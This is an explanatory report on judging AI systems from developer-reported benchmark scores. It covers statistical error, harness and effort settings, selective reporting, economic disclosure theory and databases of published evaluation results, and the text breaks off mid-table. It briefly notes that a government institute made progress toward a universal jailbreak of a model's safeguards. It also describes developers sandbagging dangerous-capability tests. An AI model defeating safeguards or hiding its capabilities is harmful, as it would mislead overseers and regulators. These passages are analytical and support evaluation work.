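# Choosing among AI systems when nearly all evidence comes from their developers

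## What a reported score consists of and who produces it

Companies that build AI systems publish test results when they release them, and an organisation choosing between systems often has little other evidence at first. Most of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, used to test many systems. Benchmarks have influenced the direction of the field for decades. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) recounts how AI's failure to beat simple statistical methods on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped to cut off funding for years, and how a success on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. A developer-reported score is a test result produced and published by the organisation that made or sells the system. A third-party score is a result for the same system from someone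 who neither made nor sells it.

A buyer choosing a system for programming work in mid-2026 might compare two developers' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks at a computer's command line. Anthropic reported 84.3% for Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI reported 83.4% for GPT-5.5. R&D World (2026) printed both figures in one table and noted that OpenAI's run used Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Fable 5 is a model called Mythos 5 with safety filters in front, and when a filter fires partway through a task, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% without that handover, but Anthropic offered it only to a small group of approved organisations.

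To conclude from scores of 84.3 and 83.4 that Fable 5 is the better system, a buyer would need to know several things that the two percentages don't show. Both developers must have run the same tasks, counted success by the same rule, and given their models comparable tools and time. The 0.9-point gap must be larger than chance would produce. Each developer must have tested the product it sells, and skill at these tasks must carry over to the buyer's own.

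### What goes into the number

The name of a benchmark usually refers to an ability, such as coding or mathematical reasoning. Nobody can measure such an ability directly, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls it a "construct", a term from the social sciences. Whether a test measures the construct it is meant to measure is its construct validity, the subject of *Measuring what Matters* (2025). One check is whether several tests of the same ability agree, and they don't always. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) has six rows under "Coding". A buyer could conclude from one that Astra codes far better than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from another that the two are about equal. Astra leads by 57.9% to 19.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and by 74.1% to 73.8% on DeepSWE.

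Two runs of the same benchmark may also cover different tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs benchmarks itself, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A model that solved 70% of those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on the 23 missing problems. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its new GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI also noted that Fable's results left out nine tasks in which a fallback model had been used.

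The metric is the rule that turns answers into a number. On SRE-Bench, a test of software reverse engineering, OpenAI reported a success rate of 88.0% for GPT-6 Astra with one try at each task and 99.2% with up to four. A buyer who wants unattended work needs the one-try rate, though the four-try rate may matter more if staff will check each answer and try again.

The test conditions are everything about a run except the model and the tasks. They include the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the reasoning effort (how long the model may think before answering) and the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it tools and collects its answers. These conditions can affect scores greatly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on ARC Prize's own benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness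 and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for keeping the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI's launch table set the 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the harness explained in a footnote. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, and that the comparison spread widely without the caveat, including through TNW's own coverage.

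A score also depends on how the answers are graded. Multiple-choice tests need only a program that finds the chosen letter, and coding tests usually run the model's code against prepared checks. For open-ended answers, testers often use a second AI model as the grader, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of grader can shift the score noticeably. OpenAI used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the answers of Anthropic's models on a health benchmark in its Astra table.

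### How much of a percentage is chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of tasks its authors could have included. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. If a system passes a share $p$ of $n$ independent tasks, each simply passed or failed, then

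$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 80% on 200 tasks has a standard error of the square root of 0.16/200, or about 2.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 74.5% to 85.5%.

The difference between two systems' scores is more uncertain than either score, because both carry error. Its standard error is the square root of $SE_A^2 + SE_B^2$, which comes to 4.0 points for two scores near 80% on 200 tasks each. A gap must then reach almost 8 points to exceed what chance alone would usually produce. The buyer's gap on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is 0.9 points. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a testing firm's report on a later model, lists 267 tasks in its run of that benchmark. With that many tasks, the difference has a standard error of at least 3.2 points, and more if some of the 267 are repeat attempts at the same task, so the buyer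 can ignore the gap.

An easier way to make the comparison more precise is to give both systems the same tasks and, as Miller recommends, subtract one system's result from the other's on each task. A task that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other, so subtracting removes the variation they share. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the 4.0 points of uncertainty in the example shrink to 2.8. But this method requires task-level results for both systems, and a launch table gives only totals.

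The simple formula can also understate the standard error. When a benchmark asks many questions about one passage of text, the answers are not independent, and Miller found that the correct standard error on one such reading test was three times what the formula gives. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using the approximation behind the formula for benchmarks of fewer than a few hundred tasks. For example, if a model answers every question on a ten-question test correctly, then $p = 1$ and the formula gives a standard error of zero.

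Models also answer with some randomness, and *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such statistics, notes that scores from two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Testers can average out this randomness by repeating each question. Repetition doesn't correct for a wrong setting or a lenient grader, because these shift the scores in the same direction on every run.

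### Who runs the tests, and with what access

Developers have the most access to their models and can test them before release, at any setting, with or without safeguards. Other parties publish their own figures for few of the developers' results.

A benchmark's creators have the tasks and answers, and sometimes keep some of them private so that developers can't train on them, but they still need access to the developer's model. When Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and outputs from Fable 5, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because they would have given Anthropic its private questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes this case and the difficulties other testers had.

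Testing firms and institutes run the same tests on many models, mostly through the paid interface that any customer can use. Some get access before release, as the firm Artificial Analysis did with Fable 5 and the institute METR did with Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) reports that it had access through the programming interface and some information from Anthropic, that no payment was made, and that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

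Government bodies test mainly for danger, and they too depend on developers for early access. Anthropic reports that the UK AI Security Institute had a brief initial period to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and in that time made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that would defeat those safeguards across many kinds of request.

Buyers usually get access last, except for a few early customers whose praise then appears in the launch announcement. But only buyers have the work they want done.

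### Why a buyer may get less than the score

A reported score can differ from the performance a buyer gets for five reasons: a different definition, different test conditions, selective reporting, training towards the test, and a mismatch between the test and the buyer's work. These need different responses, and a buyer who treats them all as dishonesty will choose the wrong one.

A reported score depends on how it is defined. Vals AI ran Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, many of which set off the model's biology and chemistry filters. With Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable refused, the score was 93.18%, second among the models Vals had tested. With every refusal counted as a failure, it was 55.56%, in 94th place. Both scores are correct under their own definitions. Here the buyer needs to read the definition and, where the developer has published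 enough detail, recalculate the score rather than run a new test, which would add no information.

When test conditions differ, calculation can't correct the scores, so someone has to run the test again. OpenAI states that the scores in its Astra table are the highest at any effort level, and that its research set-up may produce slightly different output from ChatGPT. The effect of effort level varies by test. On ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort. A company that plans to run the model at low effort to save money should test it at that level.

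Selective reporting means publishing some results and withholding others because of how they came out. Outsiders can rarely prove the motive. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a 2024 essay by Chan, a researcher who works on model evaluations, notes that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o covered only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3, and raises the possibility that GPT-4o did worse on the other four. Rerunning the six would not have settled that question. A buyer needs the missing results, either from the developer or from someone who runs the whole list on every model.

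Training towards the test raises a score without raising the underlying ability to the same degree. The crudest form is contamination, where test questions or answers appear in the material a model trained on or can look up during the test. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a new set of 20 flaws from the preceding three months. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules, which may explain part of the drop, and the two scores can't show how much is due to familiarity with the old flaws. Only new tasks could have exposed the gap, so the remedy is a held-out test, whose tasks the developer has never had access to.

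A score can be free of all these faults and still not measure the work a customer needs done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index. Customers can solve this problem only by testing systems on their own tasks. Developers are least to blame for it, since no developer knows every customer's work.

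Plain error and fabrication are rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that came with the model, was corrected on 22 September to replace the results of health evaluations that OpenAI had run with a wrong configuration. Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Fable 5 in June because it had described a change to one benchmark's grading that was not yet in the published runs. Developers who log such corrections deserve some credit, and a buyer should check for a newer version before quoting a figure. Chan considers outright fraud rare. To guard against it, a buyer needs an independent re-run and a contract with remedies.

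An outsider who repeated a developer's run with the same tasks and settings would mostly get the same score in all five of the more common cases. Exact repetition catches errors and fabrication, and sometimes a lucky run that the developer picked from several. When outsiders' re-runs match developers' scores, this is therefore evidence that the developers reported honestly, but weaker evidence of how well the product will serve a particular buyer.

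### Why developers' evidence is still the best available

Often only the developer could have produced a reported score. On launch day it has had the model for longer than anyone else, and it can afford the tests. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra, across two harnesses and six effort levels, cost about $358,000 in total. Ordinary office-style tasks cost less, but the expense still adds up. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the cost of a single task in its index at $26.54.

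Developers also know how to run their own models. Getting a system's best performance on a test is called elicitation, and outsiders can get it badly wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such a case. The standard harness threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game afresh, and it also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher figure, but it also used these settings in its own products, so customers of those products were getting something closer to the 38.3% system. ARC Prize defends its plain harness as the fairer way to compare developers, and now publishes both kinds of result, labelled.

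## What theory predicts when sellers report on their own products

The developer of an AI system knows more about it than any customer does, and earns more when customers think well of it. Economists have studied sellers in this position since 1970, mostly with used cars, company shares and boxes of fruit as examples. Their models specify when a buyer can trust what a seller publishes and what to infer when a seller publishes nothing.

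### Markets where buyers can't see quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) begins with used cars. An owner knows whether a car is good but a buyer can't tell, so good and bad cars must sell at the same price. That price reflects average quality and is too low for the owners of the best cars, so they keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars keep theirs too.

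In Akerlof's numerical example, the market disappears. Quality $x$ is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at $x$ and a buyer values it at $1.5x$, so every car should change hands. But at any price $p$ up to 2, only owners who value their cars at less than $p$ will sell. The cars on offer have an average quality of $p/2$, which a buyer values at $0.75p$, less than the price. At prices above 2, every car is on offer, but the average one is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Nobody trades, although each sale would have created half a unit of value on average. Akerlof therefore counts the loss of honest business, as well as the losses of cheated buyers, as part of the cost of dishonesty.

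AI markets haven't collapsed like this. The owner of a good car gives it up by selling it, but a developer can sell the same model to any number of customers and keep it, so a low price gives the developer less reason to leave the market. Customers can also try most systems cheaply and then stop using them. The part of the argument about incentives applies better to AI. When buyers judge a whole group of products by one statistic, most of the reward for improving one product goes to the group, so each seller has less reason to improve its own. A developer whose model is unusually reliable in ways nobody measures has this problem.

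### Why silence should count as bad news

Sellers who can prove their quality have a reason to disclose it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box and may say as little as they like, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have earned more by saying "at least three". By the same reasoning, if the seller says "at least six", the buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six.

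Suppose many sellers offer products whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers at first treat a silent seller as average, at 50. Every seller above 50 then gains by disclosing. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so those above 25 gain by disclosing too, and so on until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose. Economists call this unravelling. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a version for a salesman who may conceal any of several pieces of data but may not misreport them. If the buyer draws the right conclusion from every report, the salesman conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. If this held for AI, a law against lying would be enough, and requiring developers to publish particular results would add little.

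### Which premises fail for AI

Unravelling requires claims that are easy to check. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" has no agreed definition. A benchmark score falls between the two. An outsider can check it with enough money, the same tasks and a full description of the run, but that description is often missing. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 review, cites a survey that found only four benchmarks with scripts for replicating the results.

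When checking costs more than the difference in value between the best and worst products, the lemons problem returns. Grossman's remedy is a warranty on an outcome that both sides can easily observe. A lawyer who can't prove their skill can charge $10,000 for a win and $1,000 for a loss. An AI vendor could similarly charge for each customer complaint its system resolves. The basic warranty model assumes that the customer can't affect the chance of failure, but a company that buys an AI system writes the instructions, supplies the data and chooses the tasks. Even the vendor of a good product therefore has reason to refuse a full warranty.

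Buyers must also agree on what makes one product better than another. Grossman assumes identical consumers, and Milgrom reduces quality to a single number. Buyers of AI want different things, so they may rank the same systems differently. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated market in which each AI system has two qualities. One is accuracy, which outside tests can measure. Some of the bad systems are as accurate as the good ones and fall short only on the second quality. The seller of such a system could disclose everything about its accuracy without helping buyers tell that it is bad.

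The seller may even prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* describes "sandbagging", in which a developer deliberately understates what a model can do, for instance to avoid safety regulation. A missing result on such a test could therefore mean that the model scored higher than the seller wanted.

The premise that fails most clearly is that buyers know what evidence the seller has. Milgrom acknowledges that in his model the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know," but no customer can verify that statement when an AI developer makes it. OpenAI might have had poor scores on the four benchmarks missing from its GPT-4o announcement, or it might never have run them. An auditor could settle such questions, but an auditor paid by the developer has its own incentives.

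### Sellers who may have nothing to show

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold facts such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the earnings. In his model, investors can't tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who doesn't have one.

The effect is easy to work out for a simple case. Take 200 sellers whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Half of them, regardless of quality, have evidence of it. Suppose that sellers with evidence publish it only if their quality is above some threshold $t$. The silent group then contains the 100 sellers without evidence, who average 50, and $t$ sellers who are hiding evidence, who average $t/2$. The average quality of the silent group is

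$$\frac{100 \times 50 + t \times t/2}{100 + t}$$

Buyers who reason correctly will value a silent seller at this average. A seller exactly at the threshold must do equally well by publishing, which earns $t$, and by staying silent, which earns the average. Setting the two equal gives

$$t^2 + 200t - 10{,}000 = 0, \qquad t = 100(\sqrt{2} - 1) \approx 41.4$$

Sellers with evidence publish it if their score is above about 41 and withhold it if their score is lower. A seller with a score of 35 stays silent because buyers will think it may never have run the test. Unravelling starts but then stops, because some sellers really have no evidence to publish.

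Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, give the general condition. If a share $q$ of sellers has evidence, $m$ is average quality and $F(x)$ is the share of sellers with quality below $x$, then

$$\frac{1-q}{q}\,(m - t) = \int_0^t F(x)\,dx$$

With quality spread evenly from 0 to 100, the solution is $t = 100s/(1+s)$, where $s = \sqrt{1-q}$. The threshold falls as evidence becomes more common:

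| Sellers with evidence | Threshold for publishing | Sellers who stay silent | Silent sellers who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.7 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 41.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 24.0 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 9.1 | 10% | 90% |

A buyer can therefore infer very little from a developer's silence about a benchmark released last week, but silence about one that every competitor routinely runs is much more suspicious. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski show that the same reasoning works if the seller has only a noisy measurement of quality. Buyers should then value the product at its expected quality given that measurement, which is usually somewhat lower than the score when the score is very high.

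The option to hide bad results can also affect which products developers build. *Disclosure and Choice* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) describes someone who must choose between a safe project that yields 4 and a risky one that yields 0 or 6 with equal chance, and who benefits when observers believe the outcome is high. Observers can't see the choice. If they expect the safe project, they will take silence to mean 4, so someone who secretly picks the risky project can publish a 6 and hide a 0. If evidence is available half the time, the observers' estimate will average 4.5 for the risky project, against 4 for the safe one. Observers work this out and come to expect the risky project, so their estimate averages 3, the project's true average.

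For AI, this suggests that developers will favour showy improvements over dependable ones, and that they would be better off if they could commit to publishing everything. The distortion shrinks when a rival can publish the bad results. Ben-Porath and colleagues find that it disappears when the rival is as likely to have the evidence as the person who chose the project. If the rival is more likely to have it, the choices become too cautious instead.

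### Whether real buyers are sceptical

All of these results assume that buyers draw the right conclusion from a seller's silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it, and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or hadn't disclosed. The researchers also asked both players what they believed. Senders disclosed good information and withheld bad, and how much they withheld depended closely on how they expected receivers to react. Those expectations were correct on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback.

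Senders profit when receivers are not sceptical enough of silence. Suppose a sender holds a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and can reveal it or stay silent. The sender earns more the higher the receiver guesses. A fully sceptical receiver would guess 1 after silence. If receivers guess 2.5 instead, senders with a 1 or a 2 stay silent. Their numbers average 1.5, so receivers guess one point too high on average.

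Buyers who are not sceptical enough overestimate silent sellers most when evidence is common. In the market with quality from 0 to 100, suppose buyers value every silent seller at 50. If half the sellers have evidence, the silent ones average about 42, so buyers overestimate them by 8 points. If all sellers have evidence, the silent ones average 25, and the error is 25 points. A missing result is therefore most likely to mislead buyers badly when the test is cheap and standard.

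In a purchasing department, unlike in a laboratory game, several people may read the documents and can ask the vendor for the missing figure. But the finding about feedback is discouraging, because a company that buys one system every few years rarely learns what the vendor withheld and so has little chance to become more sceptical with practice.

### Publishing the best of several results

A seller can also publish a true, checkable result for every test and still mislead. Suppose a developer runs a benchmark ten times and publishes only the best run. The runs are equally good and differ by chance, following a normal distribution (the bell curve). Measure each result in standard deviations from the mean. The probability that one run falls below $z$ is $\Phi(z)$, so the probability that all $n$ runs do is $\Phi(z)^n$. Differentiating gives the density of the best result, and the expected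 best result is

$$E_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the normal distribution. This comes to 0.56 for two runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, publishing the best run inflates the score by 1.1, 3.1 and 5.0 points respectively.

Most of the gain from picking the best run comes from the first few runs, but further runs can still decide a close comparison. A developer that can afford a hundred runs will beat an equally good rival that picks from ten by 1.9 points on average, about twice the 0.9-point gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A reader who knows the number of runs and their spread can subtract the inflation. To a reader without those two figures, a developer that honestly publishes its average looks worse than an equally good competitor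 that publishes its maximum.

The calculation is the same for ten equally good variants of a model. If the variants differ in quality, part of the advantage is real, provided that the developer sells the variant it tested. For example, if half of the variance between scores reflects differences in quality, about 1.5 of the 3.1 points will remain on a new test. Meta apparently did not meet that condition with Llama 4. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results." If so, no single model earned all of the scores.

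### Choosing the metric

Developers can select metrics in much the same way, for instance by choosing how many attempts to count. Suppose two systems are equally good overall, and that on each of ten independent metrics the difference between them varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points. A developer that publishes the metric that most favours its own system will report an average lead of 3.1 points. Its rival can do the same with another metric, and both claims will be true. Real metrics overlap, which limits the effect. If the differences have a correlation of 0.5, the average lead falls to 2.2 points.

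An outside re-run often exposes a result that came from a lucky run. It may not expose a metric chosen because it favored the system, since the system may really be better on that metric and would then keep its lead in every re-run. If the developer tried ten metrics and published one, the buyer needs to see the results on the other nine.

Milgrom worked out what a sceptical buyer should do when a seller has $N$ results and the buyer can take in only $k$ of them. The seller shows the $k$ best, and the buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one shown. Suppose a seller has ten results spread evenly between 0 and 100 and shows the best three, which will average about 82. A trusting buyer would take 82 as typical. The sceptic sees that the lowest of the three is about 73, assumes that the seven hidden results lie between 0 and 73, and correctly estimates that all ten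 average about 50. But the sceptic has to know that there were ten results, and launch announcements rarely include that number.

### What data could refute

If unravelling worked for AI, nearly every developer would publish a score on each well-known, cheap test, and only those with the weakest products would leave scores out. Frequent omissions by leading developers would show that at least one of the argument's premises is false.

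Dye's model predicts that when outsiders later run the tests a developer left out, the scores will be worse on average than the ones it published, and that the difference will be greatest for tests that nearly everyone runs. If the missing scores are just as good, developers probably skipped the tests for ordinary reasons such as time or cost.

Theory also predicts when sellers will publish results they have withheld. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, argue that if investors learn bad news independently and managers then release figures that are less bad than feared, the managers reveal that they had been withholding them. In the example with quality from 0 to 100, suppose an outside test establishes that a silent seller's quality is at most 50. The threshold for publishing drops from 41.4 to 20.7, so a seller at 30 who had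 kept quiet now has reason to publish. AI developers who are withholding results should likewise release old, middling scores soon after an outsider publishes a poor one.

If developers publish their best runs, independent repeats should score lower on average, and the shortfall should be larger on benchmarks where scores vary more from run to run. Repeats that land above the developer's figure as often as below it would be evidence against such selection. A shortfall alone wouldn't prove selection, since outsiders who run a model badly will also get lower scores. But there is no particular reason to expect a shortfall caused by poor testing to grow with the run-to-run variation, or to disappear where the developer published an average of all its runs.

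## What developers' reports leave out and how their definitions differ

A buyer can learn something from a missing score only by knowing which scores to expect, and can compare two published scores only if both developers measured the same thing. Several research groups have examined large numbers of published results to find out how often reports make this possible. One large collection, the public database Evaluation Cards, contains 101,955 language model test results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, *Evaluation Cards*, 2026).

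### What a database of published results is missing

The results come from a shared repository of more than 200,000, which *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes. Programs collect results by converting logs from common testing software and copying figures from leaderboards (public rankings) and papers, and volunteers add others. The software behind Evaluation Cards splits each record into single scores and matches the names that different sources use, so that "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" count as the same model. This leaves 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric. For each one, the software checks whether the record includes the settings needed to repeat the test.

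For an ordinary benchmark, the only required settings are the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, and the maximum length of an answer. Benchmarks on which the model works as an agent require three more. At least one required setting was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Even a combination with every required setting can be impossible to repeat, because the reasoning effort isn't required, and it had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC Prize scores.

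Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. That party is usually not the developer. OpenAI reported only 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, 383 of 401 models had only third-party scores. Most of the blanks in the database are therefore in outsiders' results.

Well-known tests have better coverage than the 98.2% suggests. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of the 401 models had scores from two or more organisations, so a buyer has a fair chance of finding a second score on a famous benchmark. The chance also depends on the product, since Batzner and colleagues found that five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently evaluated systems. On agentic benchmarks, which come closest to the work that companies buy AI systems to do, the developer was the only source in 15.1% of cases,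 compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks.

In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had used the same metric for the same model and benchmark, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. For example, GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, was 84.7% according to the website LLM Stats and 98.9% according to Artificial Analysis. Some of the gaps may come from errors in matching model names. The database has scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two organisations may have tested different ones.

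### Withheld by the developer or lost in the copying

Developers look worst in a comparison of 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. On average, outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and developers' records contained 0.0%. A blank can mean that the developer never published the setting or published it somewhere a program didn't find it. The percentages don't separate these two cases, but there are signs that many settings were overlooked.

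The repository also lacks information that isn't secret. On average across its 31 data formats, only 3% of records include the model's licence and 3% its size. Anyone can look up both for an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the public can download), so secrecy can hardly explain most of these gaps. A few very large sources that contain little more than scores also dominate the totals. If every format counts equally, 27% of records name the platform that ran the model, but if every record counts equally, only about 2% do.

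A database can also miss settings because of how developers describe them. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported using default sampling settings on a coding benchmark. A reader who knows the default temperature can fill in the value, but a numeric database field would probably stay blank. Outsiders' results more often come as harness logs, which can record the temperature automatically. Researchers could measure the effect by searching the 180 developers' reports by hand. Without that check, the comparison is better evidence that developers' settings are hard to find than that developers hide them.

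The same caution applies to the finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, or about three of 28 fields. Much of this documentation comes from cards that a language model writes using each benchmark's paper and web pages. The median is low mostly because the software had written cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card had 93% of the fields and those without had 11%.

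Errors in matching names could push the results either way. In a manual check of 200 names of each kind, the software had correctly matched 98.3% of model names, 86.7% of metric names and 77.4% of benchmark names. If errors are independent and as common among results as in these samples, about a third of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric have at least one wrong label. Treating one benchmark as two hides cases where two parties ran the same test, which inflates the 98.2% figure, while merging two benchmarks creates false disagreements.

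A reader can't tell whether a score is correct from how well the developer documented its settings. Batzner and colleagues re-ran tests from HELM, a Stanford University test suite that publishes each model's individual answers. On one reasoning test, HELM's records for the open-weight model Pythia contained only empty answers, which all scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it produced answers but still scored low. Studies of documents can show what a reader can check, but someone has to run the test to find out whether an undocumented score is wrong.

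### Where rivals' scores come from

Launch reports usually compare a new model's scores with its rivals', so a buyer also needs to know who produced the rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, drawn at random from 64 linked in the documentation of a popular software library. For eight, the developers had re-run all the rival models under one evaluation set-up. For 22, they had taken some or all of the comparison scores from other reports, and for another 11 it wasn't clear whether they had. Eight reports included some third-party evaluation.

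Türkoğlu had two language models read every report independently and a third settle their disagreements, while a script checked that each supporting quotation appeared in the report. No person has checked the coding. The first two models agreed on re-running for 85% of reports, on copying for 82% and on third-party evaluation for 93%, so each count could be off by a few reports. The sample excludes closed models such as GPT and Claude. It also excludes 80 of the library's 171 model designs because their documentation links to no paper, and these are probably the worst documented.

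A developer that tests a competitor's model chooses the prompt, tools and settings, and has little reason to search for the ones that suit that model best. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, argues that quoting a public result can be better than re-running the test if the source is clear and the test conditions match. Marie's concern is that the new model may get the newest harness and the highest effort setting while its rivals are represented by older or lower-effort results.

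Marie compared the launch tables of four models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released within about a week around the start of September 2026. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the developers reported 67.4% for Fable 5.1, 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (73.8% in OpenAI's table), 75.4% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't come from one controlled experiment, so they don't establish a ranking.

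Developers copied many of the rivals' scores in these tables from one another. Google took a score of 75.4% for Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, from Anthropic's announcement. OpenAI's row for Terminal-Bench 4.0 repeats four figures from Anthropic's table and adds Google's figure for Gemini. A buyer who finds the same score in three launch tables may have found a single measurement that two developers copied. A database that counts how many organisations report a score could wrongly include such copies as independent agreement.

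When the developers' tables differed, the gaps were sometimes large. Meta reported 68.3% for Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0, 7.1 points below Anthropic's figure. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7%. Both tables put Opus 5 ahead, but a buyer who compared Anthropic's score for Opus 5 with Meta's score for Sol would conclude that Sol was almost 20 points better.

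### Transparency scores for whole companies

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on how much they disclose, using 100 indicators covering topics from training data to usage policies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), was published in December 2025 and scored 13 companies, which averaged about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

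Only a few of the indicators concern tests of ability. Companies usually published the results of such tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so buyers can't judge how much that overlap may have raised the scores.

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but this doesn't show that companies disclosed that much less. The 2025 edition was the first to change the indicators, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Wan and colleagues also scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Six companies lost a combined 93 points between the two editions. Meta and Mistral accounted for 66 of these, while Anthropic lost five and Google six. Some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training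 compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

Scores also depend on how much work a company puts into the index. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to gather. The scores are also of little use for judging current products, because they are based on earlier models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists these models, which include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Buyers may find the indicators more useful than the scores, as a list of questions to ask a vendor.

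### SWE-bench Verified under changing conditions

Reading reports line by line can reveal differences that a database misses. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI has since retired, appeared in the launch reports of all the leading developers, and they ran it in many ways:

| System | Set-up |
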